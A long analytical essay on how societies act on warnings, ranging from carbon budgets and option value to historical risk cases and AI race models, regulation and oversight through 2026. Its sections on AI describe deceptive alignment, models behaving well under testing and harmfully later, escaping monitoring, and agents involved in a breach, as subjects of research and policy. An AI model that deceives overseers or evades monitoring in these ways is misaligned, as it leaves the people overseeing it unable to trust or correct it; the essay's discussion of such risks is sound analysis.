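Here M is the stock of a pollutant, E is yearly emissions, β is the share of emissions that adds to the stock, and δ is the share of the stock that disappears naturally each year. Suppose the stock is 100, emissions add 2 a year, and 1 percent of the stock disappears each year. The stock grows to 101 after a year. If governments halve emissions, the stock stays at 100 and does as much harm as before. If they end emissions, the stock falls to 99 after a year and takes 69 years to halve.

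This is why the IPCC found in 1990 that holding carbon dioxide levels steady would take a very deep cut in emissions. Carbon dioxide is more persistent than the equation suggests. Oceans and plants absorb much of it within a century, but some stays in the air for thousands of years. When emissions reach zero, warming mostly stops, but the world does not cool down for centuries. Sulphur dioxide, by contrast, leaves the air within days, so the air became cleaner almost as soon as power plants cut their emissions, although acid remained in the soil.

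Ice sheets respond even more slowly. Lenton and colleagues estimated that people might already have committed their descendants to a sea-level rise of about 10 metres. At 1.5°C of warming the rise could take 10,000 years, but above 2°C it could take less than 1,000. So even if nobody can now prevent the rise, governments can still slow it, which would give people more time to move away from the coast.

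### The carbon budget

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming reaches a given level. The Global Carbon Project estimates the budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes, and the world emits 43.3 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, the budget would last about three and a half years.

It would last twice as long if emissions fell in a straight line to zero. On a graph, total emissions during the decline form a triangle. Its height is E, the current yearly emissions, and its length is T, the number of years to zero, so its area is ET/2. Setting that equal to the remaining budget, B, gives

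T = 2B/E.

With today's figures, T is 300 divided by 43.3, or about 7 years.

By the same calculation, the budget at the end of 2015, just after governments adopted the Paris Agreement, was roughly 616 billion tonnes. That includes estimated emissions of about 466 billion tonnes for the eleven years from 2016 to 2026. The estimate works backwards using the Global Carbon Project's finding that total emissions grew by about 0.3 percent a year over the past decade.

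| | End of 2015 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining budget (billion tonnes) | 616 | 150 |
| Yearly emissions (billion tonnes) | 41.5 | 43.3 |
| Length of a straight-line decline to zero | 30 years | 7 years |
| Cut needed every year (billion tonnes) | 1.4 | 6.2 |

Eleven years of delay shortened the time available to cut emissions to zero by 23 years. Each year of steady emissions shortens it by two years, so if governments took two more years to begin, they would have only about three years to reach zero. The pandemic cut fossil emissions by about 2 billion tonnes in 2020. Staying within the emissions budget now would require a cut three times as large every year for seven years.

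The 2015 figure is approximate because scientists keep revising the budget. Lenton and colleagues put the budget at about 500 billion tonnes in 2019, which would make the decline from 2015 last about 32 years instead of 30. Either way, the time available in 2015 roughly matched the 30 years they thought the world would need to reach net zero. The time needed is now more than four times the time available, which is why UNEP considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable.

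### A choice between acting and waiting

The carbon budget shows what is lost by delaying when a danger is certain, but if the danger might not be real, waiting can avoid the cost of an unnecessary response.

Suppose that acting now costs 10 and removes a danger that has a 0.2 chance of being real. A government that waits will find out whether the danger is real. If it is not, the government loses nothing by waiting. If it is, there is a probability q that the point of no return has already passed, in which case the loss is 100. Otherwise a late fix still works and costs 15.

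If the danger is real, waiting costs an average of 100q + 15(1 − q), or 15 + 85q. The chance that it is real is 0.2, so the expected cost of waiting is 3 + 17q. This is less than 10 only if q is below 7/17, or about 0.41.

| Chance that it is too late (q) | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 0.41 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 13.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 10 |

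Waiting can be the better choice even though the late fix costs 50% more than acting now, because there is an 80% chance that no fix will be needed. But the result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, waiting would be better only if q were below about 0.04. If the loss stayed at 100 but the danger had a 50% chance of being real, q would have to be below 0.06.

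The value of q depends on politics as well as nature. A late fix may be physically possible when the facts become clear but impossible by the time a slow government has agreed on it. Slow governments therefore have more reason to act early, though they are also less likely to do so.

The example also assumes that waiting reveals the truth and that people accept it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of forty years of attempts to manage such risks, describes an argument by Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters that fish can disappear while people dispute how many they can safely catch. Nobody knows the exact number, and those who profit from a larger catch press officials to choose an optimistic estimate.

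A government can also spend a little now to keep a late fix possible. Suppose q is 0.6, but spending 2 on preparation would lower it to 0.1. The expected cost is then 6.7 (2 for preparation plus 4.7 for waiting), which is lower than the cost of acting fully now or waiting without preparation. Test laboratories, vaccine research and asteroid surveys are preparations of this kind.

### The value of keeping options open

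*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) explained why such flexibility is valuable. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) later set out the basic model, in which a society chooses whether to preserve or develop a piece of land now, and again later when people know what each use is worth. Development is permanent.

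Suppose that building on a forest is worth 2 in the first decade and 10 afterwards. Leaving the forest alone is worth nothing in the first decade and then either 16 or 0, with equal chances. Its average value is only 8, so a planner who compares averages builds at once and expects 12 in total. A planner who waits a decade can keep the forest if it proves to be worth 16 and build if it does not, for an average of 13. Waiting is therefore better, even though the forest is on average the less valuable use of the land.

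A planner who waited but learned nothing would build in the second period and get 10. The difference between 13 and 10 is the option value:

option value = E[max(build, keep)] − max(E[build], E[keep])

E means the average over what might happen. The first term is the result of learning before choosing, and the second is the result of choosing based on averages. Option value is never negative, and it does not depend on disliking risk. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, had used averages anyway. Henry applied the idea to a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and proved that planners who rely on averages make irreversible decisions too often.

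### Prevention can be irreversible too

Option value can favour limiting pollution early, since a government can relax the limit later but cannot bring back an extinct species. It can also favour waiting, because money spent on prevention may be impossible to recover. Fisher showed that the forest model is mathematically equivalent to one that Avinash Dixit and Pindyck had developed for a company deciding whether to build a factory, where the irreversible step is spending the money. Scrubbers on power plants are the same kind of investment. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) examines the conflict between emitting less now, in case the damage proves permanent, and spending less now, in case the equipment proves unnecessary.

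Several models of climate policy supported waiting. Pindyck's review *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (2006) describes a study in which Kolstad found that only the risk of wasted equipment mattered. In Kolstad's model, warming built up so slowly that later governments could always correct a mistake by cutting emissions a little more. Pindyck's own models also supported waiting for stronger evidence.

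These models left out catastrophes. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel included a disaster that would strike once pollution reached some unknown level, and found that the best policy was to keep pollution within fixed limits. Harry Clarke and William Reed found that the case for restraint depended on whether pollution made a catastrophe much more likely, because restraint would gain nothing if the catastrophe would come regardless. Pindyck concluded that research had not settled whether to act strongly on climate change immediately or wait and learn more.

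The case for waiting on climate change looks weaker now. Pindyck explained that the permanence of emissions matters most if people might later want to remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. In 2006 that seemed hard to imagine in practice, but UNEP's path back to 1.5°C now depends on it. Early spending on solar power also made later emissions cuts cheaper for everyone, so the money would not simply have been lost if the danger had proved small. And while governments waited, companies built coal plants, which are also expensive to abandon.

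### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought governments put too much faith in prevention. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that resilience is usually safer than anticipation. With anticipation, a central authority tries to predict dangers and stop them before they do damage. With resilience, a society lets people try things, learns from what goes wrong and recovers in better shape.

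His argument begins with the difficulty of prediction. Experts can imagine many more dangers than will ever occur, so a society that tries to prevent them all will spend much of its money on the wrong ones. Preventing one risk may also create another elsewhere. If regulators keep a useful drug off the market, for example, they prevent its side effects but leave patients with the disease. People who are never allowed to make small mistakes also learn less about handling large ones. Wealth and general knowledge help against dangers that nobody predicted.

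Wildavsky kept to this view after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. In a letter written days later (Wildavsky, 1979, *Trial Without Error*), he denied that the accident had refuted his claim that "no risk is the highest risk of all", replying that accidents are part of life.

Wildavsky accepted exceptions to relying on resilience. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate difficulties they could not recover from. In the act-or-wait example, resilience is therefore the better strategy when both q and the possible loss are small.

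The Y2K bug partly supports Wildavsky's argument for trial and error, since people could safely have waited to see which fax machines failed. So does the mRNA research behind the COVID-19 vaccines, much of which scientists began with other illnesses in mind. Leaded petrol is strong evidence against his argument, because the harm to children was permanent and took half a century to prove. Trial and error works only if people can notice an error and trace its cause before it does too much permanent harm.

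### Collingridge's dilemma

New technologies make it especially hard to choose between anticipation and resilience. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*). He added that by the time people can see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. By then, companies have invested in the technology and their customers depend on it.

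Leaded petrol followed this pattern. By the time the evidence against lead was strong, refiners and carmakers had designed their products around it. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling discuss a related danger, that a few experts can come to dominate a field. Their example is Robert Kehoe, the main authority on lead in the 1930s, whose work resulted in a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

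Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge, who did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, wanted societies to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. Many small power plants are easier to change than a few huge ones, and a country with several sources of energy can give one up. He was wary of projects that were slow to build, had high initial costs and needed special infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Competition could make matters worse if rivals all rushed to improve the same technology instead of exploring others. Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence.

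The historical record is better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that rich democracies have managed many technological risks well, often because a new technology did harm in a familiar way. Regulators knew that a new engine's exhaust would contain pollutants even if they didn't understand the engine itself. They let millions of polluting cars onto the roads and then made manufacturers cut emissions. Nuclear plants and airliners can fail in ways that nobody predicts, but their operators build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle.

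Governments have had more trouble when harm came through a newly discovered mechanism, as with CFCs, or depended on how people chose to use a technology. The review also lists loosely defined technologies, including AI, among the hard cases. It warns that cleaning up late counts as success only "if nature is sufficiently forgiving", since some damage is sudden or permanent.

Early control has been easiest in scientific research, because a few public bodies pay for much of it and can stop it. In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they agreed on safety rules. The experiments resumed without catastrophe, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that this outcome cannot show whether the scientists judged the danger correctly or were lucky. From 2014 to 2017 the United States suspended funding for some experiments that could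 make dangerous viruses spread more easily.

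## How far do these cases carry over to AI?

These cases carry over to AI only in part. A few companies lead AI development, as a few led CFC production, and they would give up a great deal by stopping, as fossil fuel companies would. But an AI system might hide a danger from the people watching for it, which no chemical, virus or asteroid can do. Game theorists disagree about whether rival developers would slow down after a frightening accident.

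### Six cases side by side

The table lists the cases roughly in order of how quickly governments adopted an adequate measure.

| | Asteroids | Ozone layer | Acid rain | Leaded petrol (US) | Pandemics | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1992 | 1974 | 1967 | 1925 | 2003 | 1979 |
| First binding measure | 2005 | 1987 | 1985 | 1973 | 2005 | 1997 |
| First adequate measure | 1998, for large objects only | 1990 | 1990 (US), 1994 (Europe) | 1985 | None before COVID-19 | None so far |
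| Peak of the harm or its cause | None | About 2000 | 1980s | About 1970 | 2021 | Not yet |
| Who had to act | Mainly one country | A few producers first, then nearly all countries | Countries upwind | One government | Each country, mostly for itself | All large emitters |
| Cost of acting alone | Small | Small for the US | Moderate | Small | Small | Large until the 2010s |
| Substitutes | None needed | Easy for sprays, harder for other uses | Cleaner coal, scrubbers | Unleaded fuel, alcohol blends | None needed | Expensive until the 2010s |
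| Organised opposition | None | Strong until the late 1980s | Strong | Strong | Little | Strong |
| Visible harm before the first binding measure | A comet hit Jupiter | Ozone hole | Dying fish | Poisoned workers | Deaths from SARS | Little |
| Reversibility | None after an impact | Over decades | Air quickly, lakes slowly | None for those exposed | None for the dead, but outbreaks end | Not for centuries |

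Governments acted soonest where a response cost little and no industry kept fighting it. Neither advantage was enough by itself. Preparing for a pandemic was cheap and had few opponents, yet governments left it unfinished because hardly anyone demanded it. Taking lead out of petrol was also fairly cheap, but the industry resisted and nobody could see the harm to children. Visible harm did not reliably lead to action, nor was it always necessary. After SARS killed hundreds of people, Britain still prepared mainly for flu. The United States banned most CFC sprays before anyone had measured ozone loss.

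Six cases can prove very little. Suppose asteroids, ozone and acid rain count as successes and the other three as failures. A feature that three of the six cases share would separate successes from failures perfectly one time in ten by chance. Checking six unrelated features of this kind would give a 47 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match. No feature in the table separates the cases perfectly, and many of the entries are debatable. The cases also influenced one another, since American officials modelled sulphur trading on the earlier trade in lead rights.

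### Are the cases a fair sample?

These six cases are a poor sample because they are famous. Averted dangers attract little notice, so the list probably makes societies look worse at using warnings than they are.

Other gaps in the list make societies look better than they are. Nobody counts a warning as ignored while the harm is still unnoticed, as the harm from lead was for decades. Some warnings were wrong, and counting those as disasters averted credits people with preventing something that would not have happened anyway. Civilisation also survived every danger in the table, so the cases can't show how often people fail to stop a danger that would leave nobody to record it.

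A fairer test would take all the warnings experts gave in some past year, before anyone knew which were right, and track what happened after each one. Nobody seems to have done this for dangers on this scale.

### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert argued that forecasters expect people to sleepwalk into disasters more often than they really do. His examples include Marx's prediction that ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and Y2K.

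Schubert suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what somebody actually expects, while a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts. If people act on a warning and prevent the harm, it looks afterwards like a failed prediction.

Forecasters may have a reason to blur the two. Listeners assume that somebody will act, so they find "there will be a disaster if nobody acts" only mildly alarming. A flat prediction of disaster is more likely to make them act, and so more likely to turn out false. Schubert added that an optimistic prediction can also turn out false because it persuades people to relax. Schubert did not want the bias to become an excuse for doing less about the largest risks.

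One commenter replied by listing disasters that people had time to avert but did not. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. Germany invaded the Soviet Union while still fighting Britain, although many of its generals had resolved never to fight on two fronts again. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, but its crew failed to fill the lifeboats. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders believed the authorities had solved the problem of recessions. Another commenter added climate change to the list.

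Schubert answered that sleepwalking certainly happens, and that the essay was about how often people expect it. The Titanic would count against the idea only if people had wrongly predicted an orderly evacuation. Schubert also would not go as far as the cartoonist Scott Adams, who held that humanity always avoids a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. One of Adams's examples was the nuclear war that never happened, but a commenter pointed out that the Cold War ended because the Soviet Union collapsed, which surprised nearly everyone.

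The overly pessimistic COVID-19 forecasts of March 2020 fit Schubert's account. But either side can cite more examples, and without a representative sample nobody can tell how common the bias is.

### Schubert's five conditions

Schubert later listed five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely.

1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react. A slow takeoff eases this problem without removing it, since even a few years may be too short for major legislation.
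2. People cannot tell whether the catastrophe will happen, or cannot easily see it coming. Schubert named AGI as a possible example. Experts still disagree about whether people will lose control of AI, and companies do not show outsiders everything their newest systems can do.
3. The danger does not seem pressing enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns. This described AI well in 2016. AI is far more prominent now, but a voter who worries about AI may be thinking of jobs rather than loss of control.
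4. Conflict or free-riding gets in the way. This fits AI closely, because companies compete with one another and so do governments. President Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).
5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought. The UN's scientific panel reports that nobody yet has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI.

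Schubert used climate change to illustrate the third and fourth conditions. AI meets at least the second, fourth and fifth, so it looks like the worse case on a simple count. But that comparison holds only if the conditions matter equally, which nobody has shown.

### The replies to Krakovna

Krakovna used COVID-19 as a test of how institutions would handle a slow takeoff, which started a long argument among AI safety researchers. Rohin Shah agreed that the pandemic response was worse than it could have been, but gave three reasons to expect a better response to AI.

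- Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for the virus, but a slow takeoff would give them years.
- The pandemic caused problems that nobody had recent experience of, such as a worldwide shortage of masks. Shah expected the underlying causes of AI misbehaviour to stay much the same as systems became more powerful, even though the effects would get worse.
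- Nobody can stop dangerous diseases from arising, so governments can only limit the damage. AI developers can learn from failures in weaker systems and avoid deploying powerful ones that would fail in the same way.

Raymond Arnold was astonished that anyone would expect fewer new problems from AI, which has no precedent, than from a pandemic. Arnold thought governments had failed at the simple, well-understood parts of the COVID-19 response. Shah conceded the point and added a note to the original comment that unfamiliar problems did not really explain the failure. Shah also thought it quite likely that institutions had failed on a massive scale, but stood by the arguments about time and prevention. Arnold then needed to think more about whether they still disagreed.

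The argument about time is weaker than it seems. Institutions took two months to respond when an epidemic was already spreading, and Shah admitted that AI might never produce a crisis that forces quick decisions. Krakovna told another critic that a slow takeoff is better compared to the period before 2020, when governments had left many of their pandemic preparations unfinished.

Prevention is the better argument, because developers choose whether to build the next system, but it would work only if all of them chose well. Arnold expected several companies to have similar technology two years before the decisive change, with only some of them as cautious as New Zealand was about the virus. A cautious AI company cannot keep out the effects of a careless rival's system the way New Zealand could close its borders to the virus.

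Wei Dai was more pessimistic than Krakovna. Dai expected AI risk to become a partisan issue and thought dangerous AI systems would easily find human "allies" to obstruct an effective response. Dai thought avoiding this would take large reforms to democratic politics, and that somebody would already have made any easy ones. American climate policy shows that a scientific warning can divide voters by party, but not that this happens everywhere.

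In a related discussion, one commenter listed reasons COVID-19 was an easier problem than AI. Infection is fairly easy to understand, SARS had given some countries practice, good masks are cheap, and a virus cannot plan against the people fighting it. Another commenter replied that early responses ranged from quite competent in Taiwan to highly incompetent in the United States, so failure was not inevitable. Governments in a new crisis mostly copy one another, so one well-advised government could influence many. Governments may also react more strongly to AI because it might threaten the survival of states, which COVID-19 never did.

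### Nuclear restraint

Some people think nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI than pandemics or climate change. Cutting emissions mostly benefits strangers and future generations, but leaders who avoid a nuclear war also save themselves. On this view, leaders would restrain AI once they believed it might kill them.

One supporter imagines a history in which the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war where doing so gave a temporary advantage, and destroyed each other in the 1950s. Few people find that history believable, and the supporter considers it just as unrealistic that developers would still deploy transformative AI after a series of worsening accidents. The supporter also takes the many nuclear near misses as a sign of strong pressure away from the worst outcome.

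Near misses are weak evidence of such pressure, because luck would have produced the same record. Nuclear restraint also depends on the threat of retaliation. A country can forgo a first strike and stay fairly safe as long as its enemy fears its missiles, but a country or company that holds back on AI may lose to one that does not.

### What developers would give up

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from about 2023, lists several reasons AI should be an easier problem than climate change. Many people in the AI industry admit the danger, while for decades few in the fossil fuel industry did. Delay and red tape make AI safer, but in climate policy they now mostly hold up clean energy projects. AI safety measures should also cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the world's energy supply.

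The claim about cost holds for research and testing, but it leaves out the profit and market position a company loses by waiting. DuPont could give up CFCs without much loss, but for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, advanced AI is the whole business. According to the essay, safe AI is also unlikely ever to become cheaper than unsafe AI, as solar power became cheaper than coal. If that is right, developers will not switch to safer systems just to save money.

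The small number of leading AI companies should help, because a few companies are much easier to bring together than nearly 200 countries. Six of them signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Having few companies may also reduce the pressure to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that breaking up an industry shifts more of its resources towards speed.

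But the number may not stay small. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that the core techniques are well known and that AI models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best. By contrast, CFC producers had to run factories, and their gases showed up in air samples.

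### Would a warning shot slow a race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first appeared in 2025) describes a race in which a limited AI disaster would not frighten developers into slowing down, although many people expect that it would.

Suppose two developers are racing. The first to deploy wins a prize worth 100 if the system is safe, and the other gets nothing. Deploying costs 10. The system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and if it is unsafe, each developer loses 500. Going first has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10, or −30, while letting the rival go first has an expected value of −0.2 × 500, or −100.

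| Expected result for one developer | Disaster costs each 500 | Disaster costs each 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −30 | −130 |
| Its rival deploys first | −100 | −200 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of going first over going second | 70 | 70 |

Doubling the cost of the disaster makes both of the first two results worse by the same amount, so the advantage of going first stays at 70. In general, the advantage is

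(1 − 2S)πV − I

where V is the prize, S is the loser's share of it, π is the chance that the system is safe, and I is the cost of deploying. The cost of the disaster cancels out because it falls equally on both developers. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which a developer deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. In this example the range runs from 12.5 to 137.5, and doubling the cost of the disaster extends it to 262.5.

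A warning shot therefore does not slow developers down if it only convinces them that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. It can even speed them up if each believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If a developer thinks its rival's system has only a 70 percent chance of being safe, the advantage of going first rises from 120 to 170 when the loss from a disaster rises from 500 to 1,000.

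The result depends on several assumptions, the first being that each developer takes it for granted that the other will deploy. Both would be better off if neither did, but Tan's model starts with the race under way. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which the players choose whether to race at all. Cooperation can then be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

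Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If the two developers shared the prize equally, neither would gain by going first. In the example, guaranteeing the loser a share of about 48 percent would be enough to delay deployment until it benefited the two developers together. Real companies have so far stayed close behind one another, which suggests that second place is worth something. However, Tan is modelling a later stage, when one system might dominate.

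Third, Tan assumes that a warning shot changes people's estimate of how bad a disaster would be. An accident might also lower their estimate of the chance that the next system is safe, and that chance does not cancel out. In the example, though, going first stops being worthwhile only once developers put that chance below 10 percent, so an accident would have to destroy nearly all their confidence to deter them. Tan accepts that a severe warning shot could also lead governments to make developers share the prize or put up money that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate.

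Two later models are more hopeful. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up, pause and resume while watching each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once AI capabilities get ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, they may either race or hold back, and if it is high, racing at full speed is no longer a stable outcome. In this model, a warning shot that convinced both firms that the danger was greater could slow them down.

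*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers two countries. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A winner that raced has an 85 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If two equally matched countries both pause, each can expect 1 − W/2. A country that races and is certain to win can expect only 0.85, if a catastrophe counts as 0. So neither gains by racing against a rival that has paused unless W is above 0.3.

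These models differ mainly in how much the winner gains and whether a rival would respond to restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. Tan agrees that monitoring would calm the early stages of a race, but warns that a developer who sees a rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

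### A danger that may hide itself

Unlike CFCs, an AI system might behave differently when scientists are measuring it. Researchers call it deceptive alignment when a system behaves well during testing and harmfully once it has enough power. If this happens, a long period without visible harm would be poor evidence of safety, and the warning shots that people expect from a slow takeoff might never come.

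In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but call deception "a mere engineering problem". Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and rely on safeguards outside the system. Examining the internals helps only as far as researchers can interpret them, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that this depends on how much developers invest in interpretation.

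Any point of no return for AI would also be hard to identify. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* observes that most harms from AI, like those from global warming, grow gradually, with no threshold separating safety from disaster. The exception is the point at which AI could escape human control. Nobody knows where that point lies, so regulators cannot set a limit just below it. Managers preparing for Y2K knew their deadline, and climate scientists can at least estimate a carbon budget. People who expect a sudden leap in AI capability think the last chance to act may pass unnoticed, while others doubt that a point of no return exists.

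### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think most of these fears rest on a mistaken idea of how technology changes the world. They compare AI to electricity, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Deployment is slow because companies must build products, workers must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must change. This gives people many chances to intervene, even if the technology improves quickly.

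Narayanan and Kapoor also regard races to cut corners on safety as an old problem with known remedies. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies neglected safety while other people bore the consequences, and stopped once regulation made the companies bear them. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for countries to race either, because an accident usually hurts the country that allowed it. Countries did not race to build nuclear power stations, for example, although they did race to build nuclear weapons.

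They admit that social media went worse, because its harms are hard to prove and regulators were slow. They also leave out military AI, where rivalry between countries is likely to be strongest. The 2026 breach at Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with the claim that harm comes with deployment, since the AI agents responsible were still being tested.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the false alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4. But astronomers knew which measurements would show whether the asteroid would hit, and they had almost eight years before the possible impact. There is no agreement on what evidence would settle the question for AI, or how long there is to collect it.

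Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience rather than limit who can build powerful AI. Hospitals, schools and power grids would get help finding weaknesses in their software, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully. These measures would be useful whether or not an attacker used AI. But in a later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has a poor record on resilience, which they attribute to too many veto points and too much procedure. Ordinary adaptation would therefore depend on institutions much like those that neglected the lessons of Exercise Cygnus. Krakovna has a similar opinion of institutions and disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan mainly about how dangerous AI is likely to be.

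## What has been done with warnings about AI so far?

Warnings about AI have led to binding rules faster than most earlier warnings did, but the rules are weak and some have not lasted. The United States dropped its first federal safety requirements after less than 15 months, and in 2026 it adopted a new system whose terms it keeps secret. AI companies have disclosed alarming incidents and begun to slow down slightly, though by one estimate the best-known of these delays postpones dangerous AI by two or three days.

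### Barnett's forecast

In late 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett published an essay against what he called the "assumption of an inattentive humanity". Many stories about AI catastrophe assumed that people would ignore the danger until it was too late. In one story, AI systems cause deaths and try to escape, but the public forgets each incident as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills and would be far more alarmed by harm from a new technology that grows more powerful every year.

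Barnett thought events were proving Schubert right. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI, Britain had organised an international summit, and leading scientists had warned of extinction, all while AI was still doing little harm. Barnett expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI grew stronger. He gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. For example, developers might have to test a model in a simulated world, or create many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one would expose the others. He worried most that governments would rush into badly designed rules.

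Some readers replied that people who feared an AI catastrophe had influenced the early policies by working for years to make the subject respectable. Without them, Biden's order might have looked quite different. One reader proposed China as a test, since such people had less influence there. China regulated recommendation algorithms and generative AI anyway, and the EU drafted its AI Act before fear of catastrophe had spread. Governments therefore seem to regulate AI even without such campaigning, but rules aimed at catastrophe probably depend on it. Another reader feared that officials would delay action, weaken it or divert it to lesser dangers.

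### Rules made and unmade

Biden's order of October 2023 required companies training the largest AI models to share their safety test results with the government. It came five months after the heads of the leading AI companies signed their statement on extinction, and nine years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). By comparison, governments took 13 years after the first ozone warning to agree on binding limits. But telling the government about a danger is a much smaller step than limiting it, and one president can cancel another's order. President Trump cancelled Biden's within hours of taking office in January 2025, as Loesel (2026) recounts in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, and called the reporting requirement one of Biden's most "radical practices". This removed the main American rule on AI, even though AI had improved a great deal since Barnett's essay.

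California partly filled the gap. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill, but a year later he signed a milder one that requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The law comes closer to Barnett's forecast than any other American law, but it lets each company decide how hard to look for deception. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

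The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. Since August 2025, the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce severe risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. The Commission could not fine these companies until August 2026. It has also proposed delaying the rules on risky uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Companies had complained about the burden, and the technical standards they needed were late.

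### The secret framework of 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order directing the national security agencies to build a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The agencies must then design a framework for developers to voluntarily submit new models for review up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order provided the basis for a workable system but should have made it mandatory.

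Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted users, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). That day FAI argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the "voluntary" order had created a system of compulsory approval. By then some people in the industry wished for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

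The government has shown it can restrict a powerful model within days, but outsiders still cannot tell what standard a model has to meet. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed basic questions as open, such as which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

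It is also unclear whether the government was acting on a warning. Officials cited security fears, but a critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected they were less afraid of the model than angry with Anthropic, which had tried to restrict military uses of Claude.

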